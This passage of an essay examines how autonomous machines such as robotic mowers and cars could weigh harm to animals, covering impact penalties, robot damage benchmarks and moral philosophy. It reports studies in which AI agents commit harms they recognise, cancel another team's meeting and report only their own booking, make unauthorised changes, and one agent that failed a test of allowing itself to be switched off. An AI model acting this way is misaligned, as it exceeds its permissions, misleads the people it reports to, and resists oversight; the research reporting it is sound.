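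To prevent it, they compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, as do Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The robot is then penalized only once for each effect and gains nothing by undoing it. Because some effects take time to appear, the software also predicts what would happen if the robot did nothing afterwards.

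Doing nothing is fairly safe for a mower, which can stop, but much less safe for a car. Suppose a dog runs out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and "doing nothing" means coasting. The car hits the dog in the baseline too, so hitting it adds no impact, and the penalty gives the car no reason to brake. A measure that counts every change, good or bad, would even penalise braking, because braking saves the dog. Amodei and colleagues recognised that suddenly ceasing to act can be far from passive, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. They suggested using a policy already known to be safe as the baseline instead, which for the car could be firm braking.

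### Measuring lost options

The designer also has to define distance. One option is to check whether the machine could still get back to the baseline, but then the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability:

impact = average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline, *s*) − R(current, *s*), 0)

Here R(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the machine can get from state *x* to state *s*. It is 1 if the machine is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The formula counts the options the machine has lost and ignores any it has gained.

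In a toy garden, the mower can be in 25 places, a hedgehog is alive or dead, and a flowerpot is whole or broken, which gives 25 × 2 × 2, or 100 states. For simplicity, each state that the mower can reach counts as 1. At first it can reach all 100. Once it has killed the hedgehog, it can reach only the 50 in which the hedgehog is dead, so the impact is the 50 lost states divided by 100, or 0.5.

The formula gives killing the hedgehog an impact of 0.5, though nobody specified that killing hedgehogs is bad. But breaking the flowerpot has the same impact, because the formula measures only what the mower can't undo. Krakovna and colleagues describe a more general version with weights, which a designer could use to make the hedgehog count for more, but somebody would then have to specify what matters.

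Turner and colleagues measure lost abilities instead, with a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the machine a set of extra goals that it never actually pursues. Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the best total score it could still achieve on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*:

penalty = sum over all extra goals of |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|

scale = sum over all extra goals of Q*ᵢ*(*s*, nothing)

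score = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

Suppose there are three extra goals, on which a robot could score 10, 8 and 2 if it did nothing now, or 10, 5 and 2 if it broke a vase. The penalty of 3 is divided by the scale of 20, so breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by λ × 0.15.

The extra goals can be random. Turner and colleagues tested agents in small grid worlds where they could reach the main goal with or without a side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner. Five randomly generated extra goals were enough to make the agents cautious. However, the version that learned by trial and error failed a test in which it should have let itself be switched off. And when λ was above 1, agents never reached the main goal, because doing so ended the episode and any chance of achieving the extra goals.

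*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that such methods protect only the machine's own options. If a mower's extra goals were realistic jobs, such as cutting the neighbour's lawn, killing a hedgehog would hardly affect any of them. Random goals partly avoid this problem because some happen to favour states in which the hedgehog is alive, but the calculation still leaves out the hedgehog's own future.

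### Ten minutes through the hedgehog, or eleven around it

Suppose a mower can finish a lawn in 10 minutes by driving through a hedgehog or in 11 minutes by going around it. It loses one point for each minute, and killing the hedgehog has an impact of 0.5, as in the toy garden. The scores are

through: −10 − λ × 0.5

around: −11 − λ × 0

The mower takes the detour when λ × 0.5 exceeds one minute, so λ must be above 2. People can argue about how large the penalty for an animal's death should be, but the method works with any value they choose.

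Now suppose the software has no variable for the hedgehog, because the designers left it out or the sensors can't detect it. In the software's description of the garden, both routes end in exactly the same state, with the grass short and the mower back at its station. The measured impact is therefore zero on both:

through: −10 − λ × 0 = −10

around: −11 − λ × 0 = −11

The mower saves the minute whether λ is 2 or 2 million, because an impact penalty can make up for a value missing from the machine's objective but not for something the machine can't perceive. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the same point when they write that these methods assume the machine's representation of the state is sufficient.

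Detection is often uncertain. If the software gives a brown shape a probability *p* of being a hedgehog, the expected impact is 0.5 × *p*, and the mower takes the detour only if *p* is above 2 ÷ λ. With λ at 5, it drives through anything with an estimated probability below 40 percent. With λ at 200, it avoids anything above 1 percent and may make many unnecessary detours around leaves. The size of the penalty therefore also determines the balance between missed detections and false alarms.

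Instead of using a λ, some methods set a fixed allowance for how much task performance may fall. In earlier work that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the machine reduces side effects as far as it can within that allowance. The mower can take the detour if the allowance is one minute, but if it is 30 seconds, the mower goes through the hedgehog, however severe the injury. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses this order, so that the machine first rules out unacceptable harm and then chooses the best remaining plan for its task. A mower built this way would still need to detect the hedgehog, but it would then accept a 20-minute route, and it would presumably stop if every route led through the animal.

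When a machine can't perceive an animal, a person can sometimes change the surroundings instead. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. A mower's owner could put a low fence around the corner where hedgehogs feed, and the mower would avoid the hedgehogs without any information about them. This requires the owner to know that the hedgehogs are there.

### What if the machine recognises animals that nobody listed?

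Newer vision software weakens the objection about missing perception. General models trained on huge collections of pictures and text can identify many things that no mower maker ever listed, and hedgehogs appear in plenty of pictures. A mower with such a model could have a variable for the hedgehog even if its designers had never thought of one. This answers the objection well for animals that a camera can see clearly, but not for a fawn under tall grass or a cat under a car.

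A machine that recognises an animal must also take it into account when planning. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested planning separately from perception by giving 23 language models written descriptions of a robot's situation. In one example, the robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Nobody told the models that leaving the knife on the table was dangerous, so they had to infer this from the description.

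A model that plans well doesn't necessarily plan safely. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for about 28 percent. Among 18 open models, larger ones were far better at planning, yet the share of tasks on which they avoided danger stayed between 38 and 57 percent. Three commercial models that reason before answering avoided danger on 71 to 81 percent. Stronger models have appeared since, so these shares may well be higher today.

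Some of these models may have overlooked the danger. Other tests suggest that AI agents also go ahead when they have noticed a problem. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-operating agents on everyday hazards such as allergies and drug interactions. The agent can recognize each hazard only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own. According to the paper's subtitle, the agents know the harm and "commit it anyway".

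*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 268 cases in which an agent's task needed something that another task was already using. In one case, an agent asked to book a room for eight people cancelled another team's regular meeting to free the room, then reported only that it had made the booking. Across 17 models, agents completed their own task and made the other one fail in 44.5 percent of runs. In 31.9 percent of those runs, the final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone made them disrupt other tasks less often, but some still did.

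The 44.5 percent figure doesn't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers built a conflict into every case. But an agent can detect somebody else's meeting and still cancel it, which suggests that better cameras alone may not protect hedgehogs.

A general vision model and an impact penalty might work well together in a robotic mower, since the model could identify what is in its path and the penalty could discourage the mower from damaging it. However, the things identified would include dandelions, snails and fallen apples. A penalty that treated every irreversible change alike could stop the mower from cutting anything, so somebody would still have to decide which of these things matter.

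### Robots that finish the job and break things

Robots now have accidents very similar to the one with the imaginary vase from 2016. *RedVLA* (2026), a study that looks for situations in which robots fail, describes robot arms that knock over a wine bottle while moving a bowl onto a plate.

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robots cause damage while doing tasks in simulated homes. Every object starts with 100 points of "health" and loses some if the robot hits, crushes, overheats or soaks it. GR00T, a robot model from the chipmaker Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92 percent of attempts but did so without damage in only 4 percent. It turned on a stove in 88 percent of attempts, but without damage in only 8 percent. A test that recorded only whether the door opened would have given GR00T a high score. The *OopsieVerse* test is strict, because any damage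 counts, and the simulator also tracks damage to the robot itself.

Balaji and colleagues then trained robots with a score much like the one for an impact penalty:

score = task reward − *w* × damage

where *w* is the weight on damage. On a task that involved placing a plate, robots trained on the task reward alone almost never finished safely, but those trained with the damage term did so more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a real robot arm using only simulated demonstrations that had caused little or no damage. It behaved unsafely in 15 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent for an arm trained on demonstrations recorded without damage feedback, and it completed about as many tasks. There were only 20 trials for each, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

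These encouraging results suggest that a robot can learn to be much gentler without becoming much worse at its job. But somebody has to enter how much force each object can withstand. If the simulator contains no hedgehogs, or makes them as tough as stones, a robot can crush one without penalty. Balaji and colleagues believe that language and vision models could fill in many of these values automatically. This could help animals, because a general model is more likely than a busy engineer to account for a hedgehog's soft underside.

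Other researchers have started to measure more than task success. *RoboPRO* (2026) records how often robot arms collide with objects and furniture in cluttered scenes. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether vision models can spot unsafe actions by household robots, and describes reliable monitoring of this kind as underdeveloped.

### Why specifications stay incomplete

A tester can list everything the machine is allowed to do instead of listing every harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks, specifying which emails, calendar entries and tickets the agent may change in each. An agent told to move a meeting, for example, may not send new invitations to people outside the company.

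Eleven leading models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure somewhat overstates the problem, because about three quarters of those runs involved ambiguous requests. For these requests, the test automatically treated the goal as met and counted any change before a clarifying question as a violation. Without them, the figure falls to 4.1 percent. Individual models made unauthorised changes in 5.5 to 25.9 percent of all runs, even though they completed similar shares of the tasks.

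A list of permissions works well in an office program because the software logs every change, and a tester can compare the log with the list. A mower's log has no entry for a wounded hedgehog, so the tester would have to inspect the lawn. Even for software, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that scoring criteria can't list every way a task can go wrong, so a separate check should review everything the agent did for unrequested effects.

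Outdoors, the rules are often vague. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule in the UK's Highway Code that tells drivers who have overtaken to move back "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Learner drivers pick up what this means from an instructor, but an engineer has to turn it into numbers. The researchers add that autonomous systems interact with people and their surroundings in ways that designers can hardly anticipate in full.

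Several machines together can also cause harm that none of them would cause alone, as *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) describes for teams of robots. For example, two mowers might each leave a hedgehog enough room to escape when working alone, but trap it between them when they share a lawn. A specification written for each mower separately would not cover this case.

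Mathematical precision doesn't fill these gaps. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, show how engineers can write a safety rule as a formula, such as

at all future times, distance(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ minimum safe distance

Engineers can sometimes prove that a design obeys such a rule, but the proof applies to a model of the world, which may not include animals such as hedgehogs.

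As a partial solution, Sogokon and colleagues mention writing the assumptions about a machine's surroundings into its specification. A mower's maker might then have to state that nothing alive on the lawn is less than 40 cm tall. That statement wouldn't protect hedgehogs by itself, but gardeners could tell the maker it was false.

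## How much should a machine give up to spare a small animal?

Even if a mower's software recognises hedgehogs, somebody has to decide how much a hedgehog's death should count against getting the lawn cut. Philosophers have argued at length about whether it should count at all and what its weight should depend on, but they have said much less about how large that weight should be.

### Do animals count for their own sake?

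The best-known argument that animals' interests matter morally starts from sentience, the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. Hagendorff and colleagues, who include the philosopher Peter Singer, argue that every sentient animal has at least an interest in not feeling pain. They hold that anyone judging an action has to consider the interests of all those it affects, and they see no convincing reason to give an interest less weight because of its holder's species. They conclude that similar interests deserve equal consideration.

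Critics reply that only beings capable of reason or self-awareness count for their own sake. But some people with severe mental impairments lack these abilities too, as Coghlan and colleagues point out, and they surely count. A critic could say that these people belong to a species whose members can usually reason, but would then have to explain why other members' abilities should matter.

Giving a hedgehog and a person equal consideration doesn't mean valuing their lives equally. A cut may hurt them about equally, but the person probably loses more by dying. The argument therefore gives pain more weight relative to death than a simple count of deaths would. A mower that leaves ten hedgehogs with infected wounds may do more harm than one that kills two outright.

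Owe (2021), summarising joint work with Seth Baum in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, similarly concludes that because people value human welfare for its own sake, ignoring animal welfare would arguably be an unfair bias. A maker can fail to give animals moral consideration by denying that they count or by never thinking about them.

This argument supports giving animals' interests some weight, but it doesn't establish how much. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Owe and Baum deliberately set aside how much nonhumans should count relative to humans. *Seen but overlooked* describes an apparent consensus that animals' interests count "at least to some extent", but a mower that gave up only one second to save a hedgehog would meet that standard.

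According to Hagendorff and colleagues, Immanuel Kant held that animals don't count for their own sake, but that we still shouldn't treat them cruelly, because cruelty to animals weakens people's compassion for each other.

Kant's argument works poorly for a mower at night. Nobody sees the hedgehog or acts cruelly towards it, so the injury dulls nobody's compassion. The argument would then imply that harm matters less when it is better hidden. It applies more naturally to an engineer who knows about the injuries but still sets their weight to zero.

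Kant's view also depends on the psychological claim that harming animals makes people treat each other worse. Hagendorff and colleagues cite research which found that people who favour some groups dominating others tend to hold both ethnic prejudices and a low opinion of animals. This finding fits Kant's view, but it doesn't show that the harm to animals causes the worse treatment of people.

### Putting people first

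Some philosophers who strongly defend animals still put human lives first. Tom Regan, who argued that animals have rights, imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat with room for four. Lamey, in *Food Fight! Davis vs. Regan on the ethics of eating beef*, reports that Regan would throw the dog overboard, and would do the same with a million dogs. But Regan regarded the lifeboat as an exception, because most of the harm people do to animals doesn't save anyone's life. The exception doesn't cover a mower that can go around a hedgehog by taking a minute longer, because no human life is at stake.

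Giving people absolute priority is hard to defend when the danger to them is very small. Lamey cites a study that found cattle kill about 24 people a year, and infers that raising beef probably kills at least one more person a year than growing crops. On Regan's view, that would be enough to reject beef farming even if beef farming saved millions of field mice. By the same reasoning, if braking for animals caused one extra human death in a century, no number of animals saved could justify it. People accept a small risk of death when they drive to the cinema, so they don't give their own safety this kind of priority.

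A large but finite priority avoids the problem. Suppose that braking for a cat has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody, and that a person's death counts as much as the deaths of 10,000 cats. The expected harm to people is

10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.001 cat deaths,

so the car should brake if this has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the cat. Somebody who thinks a person counts as much as a million cats would want a chance above 1 in 10. Both can put people far ahead of cats and still want the car to brake in most cases.

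Another view is that animals count, but so little that people can almost always ignore them. The philosopher Mary Midgley called this "relative dismissal". Coghlan and colleagues object that most of us, on reflection, would want a much better reason than convenience for badly injuring a dog. Some also worry that caring about animals leaves less compassion for people. Coghlan and colleagues cite Midgley's reply that compassion doesn't run out like this, and that early campaigners for animals also fought for the rights of women and children.

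Coghlan and colleagues add that people may owe more to animals that depend on them. This gives some support to laws that protect pets and farm animals but not hedgehogs. However, a company whose robotic mowers run in gardens where hedgehogs feed has also created a relationship with them by putting them in danger.

### The individual or the species?

Rarity is a separate reason for giving an animal's life weight. One expert interviewed by Tran and colleagues compared billions of humans with species that have only a few hundred members left, and asked whose life was more important. Another objected that a species isn't sentient and "only the individuals are". The disagreement has practical consequences, for example in Australia, where people cull wild horses to protect native frogs.

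The two views differ on how a mower should behave. If only rarity matters, there is reason for a mower to avoid a hedgehog, at least where hedgehogs are in decline, but hardly any reason for it to avoid a rat. If only the individual's interests matter, the rat's pain counts as much as the hedgehog's.

One can hold both views, and Owe also thinks there are good arguments for valuing biodiversity for its own sake. A designer could give every animal a basic weight for what it stands to lose and add something for rare species. The basic weight would be easier to apply, because a camera may be able to distinguish a toad from a stone even if it can't distinguish a rare toad from a common one.

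### Mice in the wheat field

Whichever of these views is right, the maker of a mower can say that it never meant to hurt anything. People usually defend this excuse with the doctrine of double effect. As Fischer and Lamey (2018) explain in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture*, the doctrine allows people to do something good that has a bad side effect if they meet several conditions, including that they don't intend the side effect. In most versions, the harm also can't be the means to the good result, and the good has to be important enough to justify the harm.

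A mower's maker easily meets the first two of these conditions, since it doesn't want hedgehogs to die and their deaths aren't a means of cutting the grass. The last is harder to meet, because mowing by day would give the owner the same lawn with far less danger to hedgehogs. So the doctrine doesn't excuse every unintended death.

Philosophers have argued about a similar case for over twenty years. Steven Davis, a professor of animal science, noticed that growing crops kills mice and other field animals. According to an article on the website Let's Talk Farm Animals (2009), he asked Regan what the moral difference is between killing a field mouse and killing a pig so that people can eat. Regan replied, in essence, that we should choose the food that does the least harm overall.

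Davis then argued that this principle favours eating some beef. He estimated that growing crops kills 15 field animals per hectare a year, based on one study of mice in English grain fields and one of rats in Hawaiian sugarcane. He assumed that raising grass-fed cattle on pasture kills half as many field animals. Growing only plants on America's 120 million hectares of cropland would therefore kill 1.8 billion animals a year, whereas using half of the land for cattle would kill 1.35 billion, or 1.42 billion including the cattle.

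Matheny (2003), in *Least Harm*, found that Davis had mistakenly compared equal areas of land, even though pasture produces much less food than the same area of crops. According to Lamey's account of the corrected figures, producing a person's yearly protein kills 0.3 field animals if the protein comes from plants, 0.39 if it comes from plants and milk, and 1.5 if it comes from grass-fed beef.

The death rate was also doubtful. In the English study, only one of 33 mice with radio collars died in the combine harvester. Owls, weasels and other predators killed about half of the rest once the crop no longer hid them. Counting only the mouse that the harvester killed, Lamey calculates 45 million deaths on half of the cropland, fewer than the 74 million cattle and calves in Davis's plan.

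This comparison leaves out the other half of the land, where an all-plant system would kill another 45 million animals. Even so, Davis's system would kill 141.5 million animals in total (45 million in the crops, 22.5 million in the pasture and 74 million cattle), compared with 90 million in the all-plant system. None of these totals is reliable, though. Fischer and Lamey found only three studies that recorded deaths from harvesting machinery, with at most 31 animals between them.

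For machines, the more important dispute is whether intention matters. Davis counts a mouse killed by a harvester the same as a cow killed in a slaughterhouse, because "dead is dead". Lamey replies that the law distinguishes manslaughter from murder, and that most people see a difference between hitting an animal by accident and reversing over it on purpose. He adds that if accidents were as bad as deliberate killings, Davis would also have to count people killed in accidents with cattle as murder victims.

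Lamey is right that intention matters, but lack of intent excuses mowing less than his example suggests. The driver in his example didn't expect to hit an animal. A farmer who mows a meadow where he knows fawns are lying can foresee killing them, even though he doesn't intend to. An unintended death can be less wrong than a deliberate one but still wrong, just as manslaughter is still a crime.

People involved with the same machine can also have different intentions. Fischer and Lamey ask whether double effect can excuse farmers who are glad when predators eat the mice, or only the people who buy the crops. Similarly, an owner who runs a mower at night hoping to get rid of voles intends their deaths, although the maker doesn't.

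If people aren't responsible for the mice that owls and other predators kill after a harvest, the toll in the English study falls to one-seventeenth. But the harvest removed the cover that had protected the mice, so Fischer and Lamey think people may share the responsibility. The same applies to a farm mower that lifts over a partridge's nest but leaves it exposed to foxes. A maker that recorded the nest as saved would overstate how well its mower protects birds.

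### When the maker has seen the data

Whether someone can foresee a death depends on how many machines they are responsible for. If each mower of a certain model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a hedgehog in a year, a death will surprise the owner, but a maker that has sold 100,000 can expect about 100 deaths a year.

This doesn't mean the maker intends the deaths. It gains nothing from them and would be pleased if every hedgehog survived. But it can no longer call them unforeseeable accidents, and it needs a good reason to leave the design unchanged.

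A good enough reason for allowing the deaths is harder to find when the maker can change every unit. A driver who sees a toad too late has no good options, but a maker with a year of data has time to think, can test a fix before releasing it, and may be able to send it to the whole fleet overnight. If the fix requires little sacrifice, double effect hardly excuses the maker, because the benefit of doing nothing is too small to justify the deaths.

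A maker that sells blades for use around animals should find out what harm they do, and ignorance should excuse it only if it has made a reasonable effort to look. Otherwise, a firm could escape blame by never examining the injuries its machines cause, while a more careful competitor would lose that excuse by collecting data.

### A rule for when to stop

One way to protect animals is to give machines a fixed response to them. Hagendorff and colleagues report that the ethicist Oliver Bendel stresses the importance of "protective routines" for autonomous machines that encounter animals. Tran and colleagues quote him as saying that such encounters often leave animals disturbed and scared, as well as injured or killed.

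A mower might have a routine that stops the blades and waits whenever the camera detects an animal. This routine doesn't require anyone to put a number on the value of a hedgehog, and a tester can easily check that it works. But a camera can rarely detect an animal with certainty, so somebody still has to decide how likely it must be that an animal is present before the mower stops.

A simple rule is to stop when

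*p* × *W* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is a real animal, *W* is the weight of its death and *c* is the cost of stopping. The weight and the cost have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of delay. If *p* is 0.02 and a stop costs half a minute, stopping is right when

*W* > 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25 minutes.

Anyone who thinks that a hedgehog's death is worse than a 25-minute delay should therefore want the mower to stop, even though 49 of every 50 such alarms are false. The answer changes with the quality of the alarm:

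| Probability that the alarm is an animal | Stopping for half a minute is right if the death weighs more than |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 minute |
| 10 percent | 5 minutes |
| 2 percent | 25 minutes |
| 0.1 percent | 500 minutes, or over 8 hours |

The rule assumes that the animal dies if the mower keeps going and lives if it stops. If the bumper would save half the animals anyway, stopping prevents only half as many deaths, and the threshold for a 2 percent alarm doubles to 50 minutes. Counting the pain of non-fatal injuries would lower the threshold again.

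False alarms matter because they reduce *p*. If a mower's camera raises 100 false alarms for every hedgehog it detects, about 1 alarm in 101 is real, and stopping is right only if preventing the death matters more than avoiding about 50 minutes of delay. With a tenth as many false alarms, about 1 alarm in 11 is real and the threshold drops to 5.5 minutes. People who put very different weights on a hedgehog may all accept a delay of a few minutes, so a better detector can settle some disagreements about whether to stop.

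How much is lost by stopping also varies. Nobody waits for a mower at night, so almost nothing is lost if it stops for half a minute. If a taxi with two passengers stops for half a minute and holds up four other drivers, the six people lose 3 minutes in total. For a 2 percent alarm, the threshold is then 150 minutes.

KitKat's case was much easier. If the taxi's software had kept a 99 percent probability that a cat was underneath, a half-minute wait would have been right for anyone who considered the cat's death worse than about 30 seconds of delay. Even if someone had taken ten minutes to come and check, the threshold would have been only about ten minutes.

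### What changes with the size of the fleet

Each machine's reason to stop is equally strong in a large fleet and a small one, because the number of animals at risk and the time lost to stopping grow at the same rate. If 100,000 mowers each have ten alarms a year, and each alarm has a 2 percent chance of being an animal, stopping every time saves up to 20,000 animals and takes 500,000 minutes. That is still 25 minutes for each animal.

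Fleet size affects the cost of saving each animal when a maker pays for a fix only once. Suppose a maker of 100,000 mowers expects them to kill 100 hedgehogs a year, and a software update that would prevent these deaths costs 200,000 euros to develop. Over five years, the update would save 500 hedgehogs at 400 euros each and add 2 euros to the cost of each mower. For a firm with only 1,000 mowers, the same update would save five hedgehogs over five years, at 40,000 euros each. Large makers therefore have less excuse than small ones for leaving a known fault in place.

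A large fleet also spreads the delay thinly, so the 500,000 minutes come to 5 minutes a year for each mower. Some philosophers deny that tiny inconveniences to many people can ever add up to something as serious as a death. On that view, the total delay doesn't matter, and the mowers should stop far more readily than they would under the rule.

### Can anyone price a life in minutes?

Many people will object that an animal's life can't be traded against minutes of delay. Regan's defenders could say that if a hedgehog has a right not to be harmed, no amount of convenience to an owner can outweigh it. The weight also looks arbitrary, because no experiment could show whether a hedgehog's death is as bad as 25 minutes of delay or 25,000. And a company under pressure can lower the weight once it has been set.

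The usual defence of putting a number on an animal's life is that every machine's design already implies one. If a mower stops when there is at least a 2 percent chance that a hedgehog is in its way, and keeps going when the chance is lower, its designers have in effect valued the hedgehog's life at 25 minutes of delay. Writing the number down at least lets other people criticise it. Governments do something similar for people when they decide how much to spend on making a road slightly safer.

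This is a good reason to publish the number, but it doesn't show that the number is what a life is worth, because accepting a small risk is different from going ahead when the victim is plainly there. A driver who takes a slightly riskier road to save five minutes accepts a tiny chance of killing a child, but it doesn't follow that she would run over a child she could see if it saved enough time.

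A sensible design could respect this difference by combining the rule with a protective routine. When the mower detects an animal in front of it with near certainty, it stops, however long the delay. When the detection is less certain, it weighs the probability that an animal is there against the delay. Somebody still has to choose the threshold for near certainty, but the mower would never drive over a hedgehog it had clearly detected to save time. In a car, the routine would need an exception for cases in which stopping endangers people.

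### A button that trades animals for speed

Once the number is in software, designers can also let the user change it, as with the button for faster deliveries that one of Tran and colleagues' experts imagined. The best argument for such a button is that people disagree about animals, and a machine's owner should be free to act on their own view. Coghlan and colleagues consider a similar argument about ethics guidelines. They reply that respecting other people's beliefs doesn't require us to stay neutral when somebody could suffer serious harm. With the button, an animal that has no say in the decision would die to save the user a few minutes.

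A button that turns off avoidance also leaves the decision to a user who lacks the maker's data. Suppose a delivery robot stops for eight alarms a day, each with a 2 percent chance that an animal is in its path, and each stop takes half a minute. Turning off avoidance would save 4 minutes a day and, if each animal in the path dies, kill one about every six days. A user who sees a button marked "faster delivery" learns only about the time saved. Some people would still press it if the label mentioned the animals, but probably far fewer.

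Kant's argument is stronger here than it was for the mower at night, because a person who presses the button every morning is practising indifference. Managers who press it for a whole fleet may feel even less, since they see only the delivery times. If one company gains customers this way, its competitors will be under pressure to follow. Two of the experts saw a need for regulation for this reason.

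The law or the maker could avoid most of these problems by fixing a minimum level of care that users could raise but not lower. Tran and colleagues mention a proposal for a "wildlife priority mode" in autonomous cars, which could work this way. A passenger in no hurry could use it to accept a slower trip through a forest at dusk.

### Insects

The stopping rule doesn't work for insects. A mower meets a hedgehog on a few nights a year, but it meets insects every second it runs, so it would never cut any grass if it stopped for each of them.

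Nobody knows whether insects feel anything. Fischer and Lamey cite recent research which suggests that some species may be sentient, and show how much depends on the answer. They start from an estimate of 200 million insects per hectare of farmland, which they consider conservative. They then suppose that 1 in 100 of these is a candidate for sentience, that each candidate has a 1 in 10 chance of being sentient, and that pesticides kill 1 in 10 of the candidates:

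200,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 20,000 deaths per hectare.

Even the highest estimate discussed for mice is only 100 per hectare. The three fractions are guesses, and changing any of them to 1 in 1,000 would change the total enormously. But if each insect's death counted as much as a mouse's, the insects would be negligible only if their chance of sentience were much lower.

For a lawn of 500 square metres, the same assumptions give 10 million insects, or the equivalent of 10,000 sentient ones after allowing for doubt about sentience. If the mower killed 1 in 1,000 insects each time it ran, that would count as 10 sentient deaths per mowing. Anyone who weighted each of those deaths at 25 minutes would count over four hours of harm per mowing, and would probably stop mowing.

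Some people will take this as proof that the reasoning has gone wrong. They could argue that an insect's death may be far less bad than a hedgehog's, because an insect may have much less to lose. Fischer and Lamey also mention that sentience may not be enough for moral standing, or that standing may depend on relationships that insects don't have with us.

Animals that produce huge numbers of young, as insects do, lose most of them early to hunger, disease and predators. If most of these short lives contain more suffering than pleasure, saving an insect may not benefit it. This is very speculative, because we don't know whether an insect's life feels like anything, let alone what it feels like. Even if it were true, it wouldn't justify careless mowing, because a blade that wounds an animal adds to its suffering.

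For insects, deciding how often and where a machine should run makes more sense than deciding when it should stop. Owe argues that if a system would do enough harm to nonhumans, it is better not to use it. The authorities on Christmas Island already do something similar for the tens of millions of land crabs that cross the roads each year to breed. They close some of the roads during the migration, because no driver could brake for every crab.

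Milder options for a lawn owner include mowing less often and leaving a strip along the hedge to grow. Running a robotic mower once a week instead of five times would reduce the number of cuts by 80 percent, and the mower would not need to detect insects. The number of insects killed might fall by less than that, because longer grass shelters more of them. But both changes are almost no trouble for the owner, so they are worth making even if the chance that insects feel pain is small.
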